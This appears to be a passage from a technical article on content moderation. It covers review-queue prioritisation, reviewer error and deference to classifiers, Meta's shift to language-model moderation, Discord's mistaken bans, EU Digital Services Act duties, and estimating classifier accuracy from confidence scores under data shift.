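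The practical version of this idea caps the forecast of future views. Without a cap, a video with a tiny chance of becoming hugely popular can go to the front of the queue even though reviewers would have time to deal with it later. In simulations using real YouTube viewing histories and invented violation probabilities, the capped ranking reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6%, and it matched the existing rankings with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. It still did better when the violation probabilities were badly calibrated, but Gocmen and colleagues report no test on a live platform.

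Volunteer moderators often rank their queues by hand. The Reddit moderators surveyed in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) had no common order. Some started with posts that users had reported, and others with posts that a filter had removed, so they could quickly restore any removed by mistake. The second group treats false alarms as the more urgent error, which is reasonable when the default is removal.

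### What more reviewers would cost

In the toy stream, hiring reviewers makes sense as long as a review costs less than 1.5, but new reviewers take time to train. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Meta's expert reviewers train for about two months before they are fully competent. New staff therefore can't help with a surge that lasts a week.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated what more review would achieve on Twitter. Three people labelled each of 540,000 tweets sampled from all public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed them only slightly more often than other tweets.

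No classifier tested could remove hate speech automatically without missing much of it or removing a lot of permitted content. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets for review. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Only about one in 22 of those high-scoring tweets was hateful, so reviewers would still spend most of their time on permitted posts.

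Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a system in which reviewers check tweets in order of score and early engagement. With the numbers of moderators Twitter reported, reviews would have prevented 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Moderation worked fairly well in English, French and German, but there was almost no effective moderation in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. A large reduction required about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because the classifiers were worse at Arabic.

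Preventing 80% of the engagement would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and about $21 million for German. For all eight languages in the study, it would have cost 7.9% of revenue. Tonneau and colleagues call this financially feasible because the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. That comparison is generous, because a company will weigh the cost against the fine it expects, not the maximum. The difference between 7.9% and 10% was also not statistically significant. However, the researchers deliberately simulated a more expensive review process than platforms probably use, and their estimates cover tweets in those languages worldwide.

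### Reviewers' mistakes, fatigue and deference

Kivlichan and colleagues, like Andersen and Maalej, assumed that reviewers are always right, so both sets of results are upper limits on what review can achieve. Even the trained native speakers who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues agreed only moderately about the boundary between hateful and permitted posts.

Even a small reviewer error rate can make a review not worth doing. If reviewers misjudge a share e of both violating and permitted posts, reviewing a post at 0.30 has an expected loss of 1 + e × (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10) = 1 + 8.5e. Leaving it up has an expected loss of 1.5, so the review is worthwhile only if e is below about 6%.

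Managers may also be tempted to make reviewers work faster when the queue overflows. Suppose reviewers normally misjudge 2% of posts. Checking 1,000 of the 1,700 posts and leaving up the other 700 then costs 2,220 in total. If the same reviewers rush through all 1,700 in the same hours and their error rate rises to 5%, the total falls to about 1,720. At an error rate of 10%, the total is 2,445, which is worse than leaving 700 posts unchecked. The two options cost the same at 8.4%. Reviewers also make more mistakes when they are tired at the end of a shift, so a platform needs to measure error rates by workload and time of day as well as on average.

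Reviewers' deference to the classifier is harder to notice. A reviewer who sees that the classifier passed a post may agree without checking it carefully, especially with hundreds more to review. Suppose reviewers copy the classifier's verdict on a share d of posts and judge the rest correctly. The expected loss from reviewing a post at 0.30 is then 1 + 1.5d, because copying the verdict leaves any violation up. If d is more than a third, the platform would be better off not reviewing the post.

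Deference also makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. In the version of the toy stream where only 180 of the 300 flags are right, reviewers who copied half of the verdicts would confirm 240 flags, making the flags look 80% accurate instead of 60%. If the platform then used these reviews to recalibrate the scores, the new scores would overstate how often flags are right. Hiding the score and the verdict until the reviewer has decided prevents this deference. The platform can also add posts with known answers, including some with a deliberately wrong machine verdict, to measure how often reviewers follow it.

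A second opinion reduces ordinary mistakes. If two reviewers each misjudge 10% of posts independently and a third breaks ties, the error rate falls to 2.8%, with an average of 2.18 reviews per post. For an ordinary post with a score of 0.30, the expected cost is 2.42 with a second opinion, 1.85 with a single review and 1.50 if the post is left up. For a possible threat with the same score and a miss cost of 50, the expected cost is 2.80 with a second opinion, 3.20 with a single review and 7 if the post is removed. Second opinions should therefore go to the posts where a mistake does the most harm.

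*Venire*, a system for communities run by volunteers, lets moderators decide when to ask for a panel. In *Venire* (2024), all six moderators who discussed when to start one said they did so when unsure of the best decision. One case was whether calling another user a Marxist was an insult. The system also shows predictions from a model trained on past decisions, which one moderator described as "a distilled version of past moderation decisions". These predictions may help newcomers apply the community's usual standard. But if every panel member sees the same prediction and leans towards it, their mistakes are no longer independent, and a panel of three may be little more accurate than a single moderator.

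### Meta's higher threshold and its language models

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's higher removal threshold and said the company's filters would concentrate on illegal and serious violations. For less serious ones, according to the announcement quoted by Kayyali, Meta would wait for someone to report the content. Meta thus gave more weight to avoiding false alarms and made "leave up" the default for less serious violations.

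The effect of such a change depends on where the affected posts go. If the toy platform raised its removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.98, it would no longer automatically remove the 300 posts at 0.95. Sending those posts to reviewers would add them to a queue that is already full. Leaving them up would avoid 15 false alarms but add 285 misses. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.98 makes sense only if a false alarm is 50 times as bad as a review, instead of 10 times.

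Meta has since begun to replace its reviewers with large language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, the models took over about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle in 2025. Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The company says the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations in tests since March. An employee told the newspaper that the models still remove or hide harmless content and that such a fast change needs more oversight.

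Both accounts can be true. Meta's percentages are relative, so they don't show how often the models or the reviewers are wrong. If reviewers misjudge 10% of posts, 13% fewer errors would mean an error rate of 8.7%, which is still a very large number of wrongful removals on a platform of that size. Results can also be much worse than average in some languages or on satire.

The price of a review probably matters more than its accuracy. In the toy example, if a review cost 1 and had an error rate of 8.7%, the total cost of reviewing a post with a score of 0.30 would be 1.74, so it would still be better to leave the post up. If a language model's review cost only 0.05, the total would be 0.79, and the model would be worth using even if it misjudged up to 17% of posts. The Financial Times reports expected savings of billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason.

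A cheap second check is less useful if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers, and many classifiers learn from the same kind of data. If a classifier and a language model both learned from reviewers who misunderstood a dialect, the language model will tend to confirm the classifier's mistakes. As people do less of the reviewing, the platform also has fewer new human decisions it can use to discover this.

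### Discord's missing check

Human review also fails if the software acts before the review takes place. In 2026, the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over about two months, according to the Hungarian news site Origo, which cited TechCrunch. The users had posted harmless pictures such as spreadsheets, chessboards, game textures and the grey-and-white grid that image editors use to show transparency. Discord's system compares uploads with databases of known harmful images, and a moderator is supposed to check each match, but a fault caused the system to ban the accounts immediately. It banned another 200 over a weekend before Discord found and fixed the fault and began restoring the accounts.

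The matching system produced false alarms, which Discord acknowledges can happen, and the review step meant to catch them had no effect on the ban. Better calibration might have reduced the false alarms but could not have fixed the review step. Counting the bans that took effect before a moderator had recorded a decision would have revealed the review failure, because there should have been none.

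The case also shows why the default must cover technical failures as well as busy days. The system could have hidden the suspected image of child abuse and kept the account open until a moderator confirmed the match. Leaving the image visible until then would be unacceptable, but hiding it protects other users almost as well as a ban. If the match is wrong, the user loses one picture for a few hours instead of an account.

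### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, except those run by small companies, to publish reports on their content moderation at least once a year. Services that use automated tools must describe the tools' purposes and safeguards and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error. The article doesn't require an error rate for human reviewers. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision, but these figures cover only decisions that someone challenged.

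Under Article 20, a platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it removes their content or rejects their report. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. In the EU, language models can therefore sort and prepare complaints, but they can't replace people entirely.

This makes removal an even less attractive way to deal with an overflowing queue. If the toy platform removed its 700 unchecked posts and half of the people who posted them complained, 350 cases would come back to the same staff. Leaving the posts up also leads to complaints, but only from people who reported them.

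## What average confidence says about accuracy

A platform whose reviewers see only one post in a thousand can't count most of its classifier's mistakes. It does have a confidence score for every post, and if the scores are calibrated, the average decision confidence equals the classifier's expected accuracy. The proof takes two lines. Group the decisions by their confidence c, and then

accuracy = Σ P(confidence = c) × P(decision is right | confidence = c)

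= Σ P(confidence = c) × c = average decision confidence.

The first line adds up the correct decisions in every group, and the second uses the definition of calibration. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, also prove that the average confidence over a sample does not systematically overestimate or underestimate the true accuracy, and that it gets closer to the true accuracy as the sample grows.

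### A low average is a forecast of errors

How cautious a system is depends on what it does with uncertain posts, such as sending them to people, so a low average confidence does not by itself show caution. If a calibrated classifier decides every post itself, a lower average means more mistakes. An underconfident classifier makes fewer mistakes than its average implies, but its scores are inaccurate.

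Suppose that some weeks after the first day of the toy stream, the mix of posts has changed.

| Violation score | Posts, first day | Posts, later day | Expected mistakes, first day | Expected mistakes, later day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 7,800 | 90 | 78 |
| 0.30 | 700 | 1,700 | 210 | 510 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 500 | 15 | 25 |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 | 315 | 613 |

The average decision confidence falls only from 0.9685 to 0.9387, but expected mistakes nearly double. The drop would hardly be visible on a chart that runs from 0 to 1. A dashboard would show the change much more clearly if it plotted one minus the average, which rises from 3.15% to 6.13%.

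Average confidence barely falls if it covers only automatic decisions. If the platform sends the posts that score 0.30 to reviewers, the average over the remaining posts goes from 0.9887 to 0.9876, while the number of posts for review grows from 700 to 1,700.

The definition of confidence matters too. Suppose the platform raises its removal threshold to 0.98. It now leaves up the 500 posts that score 0.95, each with a decision confidence of 0.05. Average decision confidence falls to 0.8937, which correctly predicts 1,063 mistakes. An average of the larger class probability would stay at 0.9387 and predict too few.

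The actual number of mistakes will differ from the forecast by chance. Kivimäki and colleagues calculate the likely range with the Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with different probabilities. Its variance is the sum of c × (1 − c) over all decisions. On the later day the variance is about 458, so the standard deviation is about 21 and the number of mistakes should fall between 571 and 655 on 95% of such days. The range for the first day is 284 to 346, so chance alone can't explain the increase. In batches of 500 posts, the ranges would be about 9 to 23 mistakes for the first day's mix and 21 to 40 for the later day's, which overlap slightly.

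These ranges are too narrow if posts aren't independent. If the 1,700 posts at 0.30 were copies of one message, they would all break the rule or all be permitted. The expected number of mistakes would still be 613, but the actual number would be about 103 or about 1,803.

### Raw confidence is usually too high

The error in this forecast can't be larger than the expected calibration error (ECE) on the same posts, because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel out in the average but not in the ECE. If a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, nothing cancels and the forecast error equals the ECE. Llama-3.1-8B, the worst model in Hu's benchmark, was right on just over half of the items. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 0.90.

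After temperature scaling, the average confidence of Hu's other five models would be within about five percentage points of their accuracy on that mix of content. But this limit applies only to the posts used to measure the ECE. When the content changes, measuring the ECE again requires new labels, which the platform was trying to do without.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) measured how far average confidence can be from accuracy. It tested twelve neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on six sets of images from other sources, including new photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Predicting no change in accuracy was off by 23 percentage points on average, while using average confidence as the prediction was off by 9.2. Average confidence was within five points of accuracy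 on two sets of ordinary photographs or video frames, but much further off on sketches and renditions.

### Subtracting the fall in confidence

If a classifier is overconfident by about the same amount before and after a change, the platform can correct for it. The method called *difference of confidences* starts from an accuracy that people have measured and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

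estimated accuracy now = measured accuracy before − (average confidence before − average confidence now).

Suppose people label a large random sample from the first day of the toy stream and find an accuracy of 0.94, although average confidence was 0.9685. Average confidence on the later day is 0.0298 lower. If accuracy fell by the same amount, it would be 0.94 − 0.0298 = 0.910, or about 898 mistakes, compared with 613 if we took the later day's average confidence as its accuracy.

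This calculation assumes that the classifier is still overconfident by 2.85 points. If the gap has changed, the corrected estimate is still more accurate than the raw average as long as the new gap is in the same direction and more than half the size of the old one. For example, if overconfidence shrank to 2 points, the raw average would be wrong by 2 points and the corrected estimate by 0.85. Kivimäki and colleagues set too strict a condition in their 2024 paper when they claim that the subtraction improves on the raw average only if the classifier becomes even more overconfident (or, if it started out underconfident, even more underconfident).

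In Guillory and colleagues' test, the plain subtraction reduced the average error from 9.2 to 7.2 points, and their best method reduced it to 5.0. For that method, they artificially damaged images, for instance by blurring them, measured how far accuracy and confidence fell, and fitted a straight line to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. This allows the two to fall by different amounts. If a platform fitted such a line and found that accuracy fell by 1.5 points for every point of confidence, the toy estimate would be 0.895 instead of 0.910.

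The fitted line was less useful when the artificial changes were a poor guide to the real ones. It gave no improvement for a network trained to cope with both kinds of artificial damage. On a set of images collected to fool ImageNet classifiers, its estimates were still off by an average of 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for average confidence. Moderation may face the same problem, because scammers also look for posts that the classifier will confidently pass.

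### Counting the posts below a cut-off

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed *average thresholded confidence*, which uses the scores in a different way. It has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled items from before the change.
2. Find the confidence level that leaves the same share of those items below it.
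3. Count the new items below that level. Their share is the new estimated error rate.

In the toy stream, the measured error rate on the first day was 6%, so the cut-off should leave 600 posts below it. A suitable cut-off is easy to find for a real classifier, which gives many different scores. Here, the 700 least confident posts all have a confidence of 0.70, so the method counts six sevenths of them as below the cut-off. On the later day, six sevenths of 1,700 is 1,457, which gives an estimated accuracy of 0.854.

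This is far below the 0.910 from the subtraction. The sample from the first day implied 600 mistakes, 285 more than the scores predicted. Which of the two estimates is better depends on where those extra mistakes are. Suppose they are all in one group of posts, and the share of violations in each group stays the same.

| | Accuracy on the later day | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from average confidence | 0.939 | 613 |
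| Estimate from difference of confidences | 0.910 | 898 |
| Estimate from average thresholded confidence | 0.854 | 1,457 |
| Truth, if the extra mistakes are among the posts at 0.01 | 0.914 | 860 |
| Truth, if the extra mistakes are among the posts at 0.30 | 0.869 | 1,305 |

The subtraction is nearly right in the first case, and the cut-off is closer in the second. The platform can tell which case applies by checking the first day's labels separately for each range of scores. It can then correct the scores themselves, which makes the raw average accurate in both cases as long as the corrected rates still hold.

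Garg and colleagues tested their method mostly on images, but also on two text datasets, Amazon reviews and Civil Comments (the collection of toxicity labels that Yadav also used). They used DistilBERT, a small language model, for the text. The table gives the average error in percentage points after temperature scaling. "Difference of confidences" here means the plain subtraction.

| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
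|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, images from other sources | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Animal photographs, subtypes not seen in training | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Civil Comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |

According to the paper's summary, the method is two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. On Civil Comments, though, its error was 7.1 points, only about a third lower than with average confidence. An estimate with a typical error that large couldn't detect the three-point fall in the toy stream. Unfamiliar subtypes of animal caused problems for every method, and a new kind of scam could do the same for a moderation classifier.

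Kivimäki and colleagues found the opposite ranking in 2024. They trained seven classifiers, none of them neural networks, on artificial data and recalibrated them with isotonic regression. They then increased the share of hard items and estimated accuracy in batches of 500. When a straight line separated the two classes, the estimates were off by an average of 1.3 points for average confidence, 1.6 for the subtraction and 4.9 for the cut-off method.

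The toy stream suggests why. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the first day has 315 mistakes, so the cut-off method counts 45% of the 700 posts at 0.70 as mistakes. Only 30% of them are, and the other mistakes are in the more confident groups. When the uncertain posts grow to 1,700, the method predicts 765 mistakes instead of 613. Overestimating probably helps with neural networks that become more overconfident on unfamiliar images, but it hurts when calibration is good.

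The cut-off method also did very badly with a classifier that gives only a few different scores, with errors of more than 20 points before recalibration. A platform that uses a language model's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 could have the same problem.

The studies also disagree about whether recalibration helps. Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence predicted accuracy better before temperature scaling than after it, while Garg and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved its predictions on every dataset they tested. Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that the contradiction may come from differences in calibration error, which neither study reported. In their own tests, the error of accuracy estimates from recalibrated average confidence had a correlation of at least 0.98 with calibration error. Some correlation is inevitable, because the estimate's error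 can't be larger than the calibration error.

Recalibration also can't make up for a classifier that is too simple for the task. When the boundary between the classes was curved, two of the seven classifiers fell to 51.8% accuracy under the largest change. Their average confidence differed from their accuracy by 15 and 27 points, even though recalibration had worked well on the original mix.

### Estimating misses and false alarms separately

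An accuracy of 94% can hide a classifier that misses most violations. *Confidence-based performance estimation* uses the same scores to estimate all four possible outcomes. If the scores are calibrated, then

- correct flags = sum of the violation scores of flagged posts
- false alarms = number of flagged posts − correct flags
- misses = sum of the violation scores of passed posts
- correct passes = number of passed posts − misses.

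On the later day, the 500 flagged posts include 500 × 0.95 = 475 correct flags, and the passed posts include 7,800 × 0.01 + 1,700 × 0.30 = 588 misses.

| | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Correct passes | Share of flags that are right | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 285 | 15 | 300 | 9,400 | 95% | 51% |
| Later day | 475 | 25 | 588 | 8,912 | 95% | 55% |

The estimates for the flags alone would suggest that nothing had changed. Nearly all the extra mistakes are misses.

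The method's estimate of accuracy is the same as average decision confidence, so it has the same weakness. Some of the method's other estimates are less reliable. When flags are rare, overconfidence about them barely affects estimated accuracy but makes the estimated number of false alarms far too low. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical images, where disease is often rare. Applying the same correction to every class leaves large errors for rare classes, so the paper proposes a separate correction for each class.

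Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) tested the method in the most detail, in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*. They trained one classifier on each of eight tabular datasets, such as records for predicting unemployment or high blood pressure. They drew 1,000 batches of 500 rows from data similar to the training data and 1,000 from data that differed from it. The table shows four of the sixteen results. All numbers are percentages or percentage points. Recall is the share of positive cases the classifier finds, or 100% minus the miss rate.

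| Dataset | Calibration error | True accuracy | Error in estimated accuracy | Error in estimated share of flags that are right | Error in estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, similar data | 0.1 | 97.3 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Income, different data | 5.7 | 81.3 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Hypertension, different data | 14.8 | 60.4 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| ASSISTments, different data | 31.9 | 58.6 | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 |

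The classifier for ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, was 94.2% accurate and almost perfectly calibrated on data similar to its training data. On data that differed from the training data, its accuracy fell to 58.6%, but the estimate from average confidence must have stayed at about 90%. A platform that relied on that estimate would have seen a fall of about four points, when the actual fall was about 36.

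The paper reports the errors in the table as mean absolute errors, but they are probably averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, because most are much smaller than the spread reported beside them. For unemployment, two standard deviations of the error were 0.7 points for accuracy, 17 for the share of flags that are right, and 18 for recall. Only 3.4% of people in that dataset were positive cases, so a batch of 500 contained about 17, too few to estimate either the share of correct flags or recall precisely.

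The toy stream has the same problem. In a batch of 500 posts with the later day's mix, the 95% range for the miss rate would be about 47% to 63%, even with perfect calibration. A platform can usefully estimate accuracy from a small batch, but it needs to combine many more posts to see whether the miss rate has changed.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for tabular data that adapts the calibration to the new mix of inputs. The method is meant to keep scores calibrated under *covariate shift*, in which the mix of items changes but each kind of item is as likely to be positive as before.

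### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues proved that no method of estimating accuracy without new labels works for every kind of change in the data. A classifier's accuracy depends on how likely each new post is to break the rule. Old labels show how likely such posts were to break it in the past, and unlabelled posts show what is arriving now, but neither shows whether the old probabilities still hold. If two sets of probabilities fit the same data, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and a single estimate can't be right for both.

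Their example uses two bell curves (Gaussian distributions), which I illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose we measure how aggressive each post's wording is. Permitted posts are centred on 0 and violating posts on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of posts break the rule. A calibrated classifier that uses only this measure flags posts above about 2.1, where a violation becomes more likely than not. It misclassifies about 7.0% of posts.

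Later, the wording of posts on the platform becomes more aggressive. The new unlabelled posts fit a mixture with 80% in the lower curve and 20% in the upper one. This split has at least two possible explanations.

The first is that violations have doubled, perhaps because trolls have arrived, but violating and permitted posts each look as they did before. This is called *label shift*. The platform can estimate the new error rate by reweighting its old labelled posts, counting each violation twice and each permitted post 0.89 times.

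The second is covariate shift. For example, a football final might make everyone's language more aggressive, while a post with a given level of aggression is still as likely to break the rule as before. The platform should then reweight the old posts by how much more or less common their level of aggression has become.

| | Posts that break the rule | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 7.0% |
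| Afterwards, under label shift | 20% | 12.2% |
| Afterwards, under covariate shift | 14% | 8.7% |

The unlabelled posts and their scores are identical under both explanations, so average confidence is 0.913 in both cases. As an estimate of accuracy, it is correct under covariate shift and 3.5 points too high under label shift. The other estimators also give the same answer in both cases, so each must be wrong in at least one.

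A sign error in their derivation led Garg and colleagues to wrongly claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier. The rates would have been equal if half of all posts had originally been violations and the classifier had flagged everything above 1, halfway between the two curves. The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only one classifier with different error rates.

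A platform that knows what caused a change can choose a suitable estimator. But if the platform rewrites its rule while the posts stay the same, the scores and all four estimates won't change, no matter how many decisions are now wrong. Kivimäki and colleagues call this *concept shift* and conclude in their 2024 paper that there is no reliable way to detect it without labels.

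## Why average confidence falls, and why it sometimes does not

In the toy stream, average decision confidence fell from 0.9685 on the first day to 0.9387 on the later day, mainly because 1,000 more posts scored 0.30. Those extra low scores could have several causes. The posts might be in a language the classifier was barely trained on, part of a wave of scams, or ones on which reviewers themselves disagree. Or a software update might have changed the scores of ordinary posts. These causes affect accuracy very differently, and some of the most damaging changes don't lower average confidence at all.

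### Splitting a fall into two parts

Average confidence across all posts can fall because low-confidence groups make up a larger share of the posts or because confidence has fallen within the groups. Suppose the platform sorts both days' posts by language.

| | Posts, first day | Average confidence | Posts, later day | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 0.975 | 7,000 | 0.975 |
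| Tamil and English mixed | 1,000 | 0.910 | 3,000 | 0.854 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.9685 | 10,000 | 0.9387 |

For each group, the platform calculates

- mix effect = change in the group's share × midpoint of its two average confidences
- within-group effect = change in the group's average confidence × midpoint of its two shares.

Summed over both groups, the mix effect is −0.0186 and the within-group effect is −0.0112, which account for the whole fall of 0.0298. So about five eighths of the fall comes from the growth in mixed-language posts, and the rest from lower confidence about them. If the calculation used first-day values as weights instead of midpoints, the two effects would be −0.0130 and −0.0056, and more than a third of the fall would be attributed to neither.

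Average confidence can also fall while confidence rises in every group, if the group with lower confidence makes up more of the stream. If confidence had risen to 0.980 for English posts and 0.915 for mixed posts, but mixed posts had grown to 40% of the stream, the overall average would still have fallen to 0.954.

How much of a fall in average confidence is attributed to a change in the content mix, and how much to lower scores within groups, depends on how the groups are chosen. A fall within English content, for example, may come from a change in the mix of sports and politics, or of text and screenshots. Neither effect measures accuracy, since both are calculated from the confidence scores alone.

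### Unfamiliar languages, topics and formats

To test a change of language without a change of content, Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues automatically rewrote labelled English posts in a mixture of Tamil and English, and in Tamil alone. They ran 3,017 posts in all three versions through their hate speech pipeline, keeping the thresholds they had set for English. The last row of the table comes from a second version of the pipeline, which reviews every post with a confidence below 0.965.

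| | English | Tamil and English mixed | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Posts with confidence below 0.965 | 19.7% | 41.7% | 78.6% |

The share of low-confidence posts doubled with mixed language and quadrupled with Tamil. The pipeline took a different action than it did in English on about 27% of posts in mixed language and 56% in Tamil. It allowed fewer hateful posts because it sent many of them to human reviewers instead, but the review load doubled and the pipeline flagged more harmless posts.

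The scores of the mixed posts mostly rose, whether the posts were harmless or hateful. Of the harmless posts that went to review in English, the pipeline flagged 28.3% after rewriting and allowed 1.9%. Of the hateful posts that went to review in English, it flagged 37.6% and allowed 4.5%. A dashboard would therefore probably show lower confidence and a higher mean violation score, and an operator could easily conclude that hate speech had increased, even though the share of hateful posts had not changed.

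The researchers also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and mixed-language versions got different actions. This reduced the hateful posts allowed to 0.3% and the harmless posts flagged to 4.6%, and sent 35.5% of posts to review. A live system would need a translation of every post to do this. The test covers one pair of languages, and the team removed about a quarter of the rewritten posts for poor quality, so real mixed-language posts may be harder or easier to classify.

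Confidence must also fall by as much as accuracy does if an operator is to estimate accuracy from it. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of how well calibration holds up when the data change. They distorted a set of test photographs in 80 ways (16 kinds of damage at five strengths) and measured the ECE on each distorted set.

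| Method | ECE, median distortion | ECE exceeded in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature fitted to undamaged photographs | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling helped on photographs, but it helped less as the images became more damaged. On advertising data with some values randomly replaced, it slightly worsened the median ECE, from 0.097 to 0.113. Completely unfamiliar content doesn't reliably lower confidence. Most networks trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers for images that weren't digits. On text, most methods became less certain when the input was unrelated to the training topics, but temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty about messages from related newsgroups.

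However, new content does not always spoil calibration. Suppose the mix of content changes, but each kind of item remains as likely to be positive as before. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that calibration then survives if and only if the items at each score have the same average probability of being positive before and after the change. For example, suppose half of the toy posts at 0.30 are about football, and 40% of those are violations, compared with 20% of the others. If football's share rises to 80%, the true rate at this score becomes 36%, and the classifier is overconfident about passing these posts. If the rate is 30% for both topics, a change in football's share does not affect calibration at this score. A platform can therefore find out in advance where a change of mix would harm calibration by checking each topic and language separately, at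 least for the topics it already has.

### More violations

A change in prevalence can make confidence scores inaccurate even if every post resembles those the classifier has seen before. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that sorts customer messages automatically. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage four in ten are. The model and the kinds of message have not changed, but a vague message is now more likely to be a complaint than its score indicates.

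Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe the correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. If s is the old violation score,

new score = s × (new prevalence / old prevalence) / D,

where D = s × (new prevalence / old prevalence) + (1 − s) × (1 − new prevalence) / (1 − old prevalence).

Suppose the scores were calibrated when 2% of posts broke the rule, and prevalence then rises to 10%. To correct a score of 0.30, multiply 0.30 by 0.10 / 0.02, which gives 1.5, and multiply the remaining 0.70 by 0.90 / 0.98, which gives 0.643. The new score is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.643) = 0.70. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would pass this post on the old score, although it is now more likely than not to be a violation. Every post with an old score above about 0.155 is now more likely than not to be a violation. The correction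 adds the same amount, here 1.69, to every post's log-odds, so it is equivalent to changing the constant *b* in Platt scaling.

To use the formula, the platform needs the new prevalence. It can't simply take the new share of flags, because the classifier misses some violations and flags some permitted posts. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, solve for it using error rates measured on old labelled data:

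new prevalence = (share of posts flagged now − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose violations in the toy stream double from 585 to 1,170, while violating and permitted posts each look the same as before. The classifier now flags 5.84% of posts. Its false-alarm rate is still 0.16% and its miss rate is still 51.3%, so the estimated share of violations is (0.0584 − 0.0016) / 0.4856 = 11.7%, which is correct. The method works even with uncalibrated scores, as long as the classifier flags violations at a different rate from permitted posts. Lipton and colleagues extend the method to many classes and prove how its error shrinks with more data, but they acknowledge that epidemiologists used the same idea in the 1960s.

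Saerens and colleagues propose another method, which does use the scores. It starts from the old prevalence, corrects every score, takes the mean corrected score as the new estimate of prevalence, and repeats. In the toy stream, the estimate goes from 5.85% to 9.0%, then 10.6%, and settles at 11.7%. The 9.0% is the mean of the raw scores, so a platform that used that mean to measure prevalence would miss nearly half of the increase.

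Average decision confidence changes even less, falling from 0.9685 to 0.9622. An average of 0.9622 would imply 378 wrong decisions, but the true number is 614, nearly all of them misses. Even after correction, the posts that originally scored 0.30 score only 0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 still lets them through. In this case, the correction makes the predicted number of errors accurate but doesn't prevent any of them.

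In tests by Saerens and colleagues, a network trained on equal numbers of two classes classified 90.1% of items correctly when only 10% belonged to the first class. The correction raised accuracy to 93.6% using the method's estimated prevalence of 14.7%, and to 94.0% using the true prevalence, so even a rough estimate gave most of the benefit.

If the scores were already badly calibrated, correcting for prevalence removes only a small part of the error. Iqbal and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of text, on five datasets, including one of hate speech. Jev has no training prevalence for the task, so they used its average prediction on earlier, unlabelled examples as the old prevalence. Jev's expected calibration error on hate speech was 0.279 before any change in prevalence. The correction lowered its error under changed prevalence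 by only 1.8 percentage points, and recalibration with labelled examples lowered it much more. On the three datasets where Jev was better calibrated, the correction had no significant effect. Moderate changes in prevalence did less harm than the calibration error the model already had.

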